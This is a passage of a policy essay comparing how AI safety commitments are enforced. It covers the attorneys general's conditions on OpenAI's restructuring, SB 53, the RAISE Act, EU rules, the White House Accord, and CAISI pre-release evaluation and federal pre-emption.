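Even if Musk's loss stands, the ruling on standing may encourage other donors to sue charities that develop AI. It doesn't help employees, customers or members of the public who never donated to OpenAI.

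### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got more out of OpenAI than Musk did, and without a trial. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and worked with California's Rob Bonta, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October of that year both said they would not oppose the revised plan, on several conditions:

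- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

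A signed memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025) sets out California's conditions. It requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. This puts the committee in a stronger position than OpenAI's 2024 announcement did, because the company would breach the contract if it ignored the committee.

The memorandum is a form of structural enforcement because OpenAI cannot cancel it without the attorney general's consent. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. To help the attorney general detect problems, senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year.

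The nonprofit must also give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The notice does not give him a veto, so he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop the change or a judge to block it.

The memorandum sets no fine for a breach and can't make the nonprofit use its powers. In a Philadelphia Inquirer article (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI could comply with most of the conditions even if the safety committee approved every release without serious review. The nonprofit's board may also give up the special stock that carries its control, although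 that would probably count as a change of control and require notice.

Even so, critics who had opposed the restructuring thought the attorneys general had achieved a lot. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete the deal without a court fight. Now that the deal is complete, they would have to go to court to enforce the conditions.

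### What the statutes require

A statute can bind companies that don't need anything from an attorney general. The table compares three of the main laws on advanced AI models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Document models; assess and reduce the risks of the most capable ones |
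| Outside check | No compulsory audit | A new state office oversees developers | The EU's AI Office can demand information and test models |
| Who can bring a case | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
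| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the European maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The developer would earn $1 million in about 13 minutes. If a release that broke SB 53 brought in even one extra day of revenue, the fine alone would not make the company wait. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit might matter more.

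California's law also gives the people most likely to notice a breach no power to punish it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing three models without the risk tiers it had promised. The group could publish the accusation and complain to the attorney general, but only he can sue for the penalty, and he may choose not to if he has more urgent work or thinks the case is weak.

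Illinois's SB 315 tries to improve detection by requiring annual outside audits of large AI models. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls it the first law to do so and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

An audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, the policy analyst Fatima Faisal Khan examines a similar audit requirement. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The company would also choose and pay the auditor. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. She adds that few firms are qualified to do this work, and that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about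 five leading developers.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This accurately describes the American statutes, which mainly require companies to publish their promises and keep them, but it fits the EU's AI Act less well. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and lets the Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

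### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These measures could help detect problems, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. A company that dismissed its auditor would face criticism and perhaps the president's anger, much as it would have for breaking the White House commitments of 2023.

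Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could see test results before a release, which outsiders could not do when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

But evaluators who depend on a company for access could face the same pressure as Boeing's in-house representatives. Their independence depends largely on whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission, whether they can warn a regulator, and who can end their contract. If a pledge let the company decide all three, the company would learn more from the evaluations than anyone outside it would.

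### Why an evaluator's staffing matters

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory pre-release evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the federal office that already tests models on a voluntary basis. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

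Suppose the deadline is six weeks, CAISI has three teams, and each team needs four weeks to evaluate a model. If five companies submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes three evaluations by the end of week four and the other two by the end of week eight. The developers of those last two models may release them in week six, before their evaluations are finished. Budget cuts could make this worse without any change to the law. If CAISI had only one team, four of the five models could be released before their evaluations were finished.

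If developers had to wait for the results instead, the last two models would be held up for two weeks beyond the deadline with three teams of evaluators. A single team would take 20 weeks to evaluate all five models. These delays would be expensive, but they would also give companies a reason to lobby for a better-funded evaluator. Under OpenAI's rule, a company in a hurry benefits when the evaluator is short of staff, which is the same problem as an enforcement agency lacking a quorum.

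Staffing would be difficult even with a generous budget. According to Khan, a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies funding of about $100 million a year. She argues that computing power for tests is relatively cheap, but that CAISI would need secure facilities and experts whom AI companies can pay far more. Many of those experts would come from the companies they were testing, and some would hope to return. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before evaluators move to industry.

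OpenAI recognises part of the problem. Its plan would delay compulsory evaluations until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI also calls for CAISI to have a permanent legal basis and better funding. But CAISI could still lose staff after evaluations become compulsory.

Even if CAISI finished its evaluation on time, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. It would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and might be liable if the model later caused severe harm. Khan thinks this could work for most risks but is weakest for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo one. The advantage is that no single government office could decide which models the public may use. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block a release or reverse it.

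As a compromise, Khan suggests giving evaluators who miss a deadline a limited extension instead of giving the developer automatic permission. American merger law already works roughly this way. Companies must wait before completing a large merger, and regulators can extend the wait by asking for more information. They can also sue to stop the deal. Beier and MacCarthy cite this system as a model for AI licences that would be based on outside audits and count as approved after a set time. Without the power to extend the wait or sue, regulators who needed more time could not prevent a licence from being approved automatically.

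The government has also held back models without any such law. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI. Beier and MacCarthy object that the administration used its export-control powers against Anthropic without clear public standards. The episode shows that officials can act quickly, but companies can't plan for unwritten rules, and officials could also allow a dangerous model or block a safe one.

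### How laws weaken

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed the start to January 2027.

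The changes were defensible because developers can follow two similar laws more easily than two different ones, and courts would have had little guidance on which risks were unreasonable. The amendments also created the new oversight office. But they removed the ban, which was the part of the law that restricted the release itself, however lenient the company's own framework was. Without it, New York mostly relies on promises that companies choose to make.

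The European Union has also postponed some of its rules. Under the AI Act, duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products were due to start a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not apply to the duties for general-purpose models.

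The European Commission justified the delay mainly by arguing that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Enforcing the duties anyway might have punished companies for failing to meet unfinished requirements. The same law also tightened some rules, adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Still, companies that prepared on time gained little, and others may now expect a further delay if they are not ready in 2027. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, that expectation could make the deadline harder to keep.

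The largest threat to the American state laws is federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit may discourage states from passing or enforcing AI laws.

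In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add a federal role in testing, and then override state laws on the same risks. The case for a single law is strong in some respects. A dangerous model doesn't stay in one state, the federal government has classified information about weapons that states lack, and fifty sets of rules could burden small developers more than large ones.

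Replacing state laws with a federal law could weaken enforcement, even if the federal law looked stricter, because of the timing. Congress could cancel state rules in a day, but Khan expects the federal testing methods, definitions and auditors to take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might face neither a working federal system nor the state laws. To avoid this gap, Congress could keep the state laws in force until the federal evaluator was operating, or immediately copy their existing duties and penalties into federal law.

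Others would limit how much state law Congress overrides. Beier and MacCarthy want exclusive federal control over the gravest biological and cybersecurity risks, but would leave states their powers over consumer protection, privacy and injury claims. ARI would allow pre-emption only if the federal law included enforceable standards, independent checks and a procedure for stopping dangerous releases. It also wants courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, so that a company could not use a vague federal clause to escape a specific state duty.
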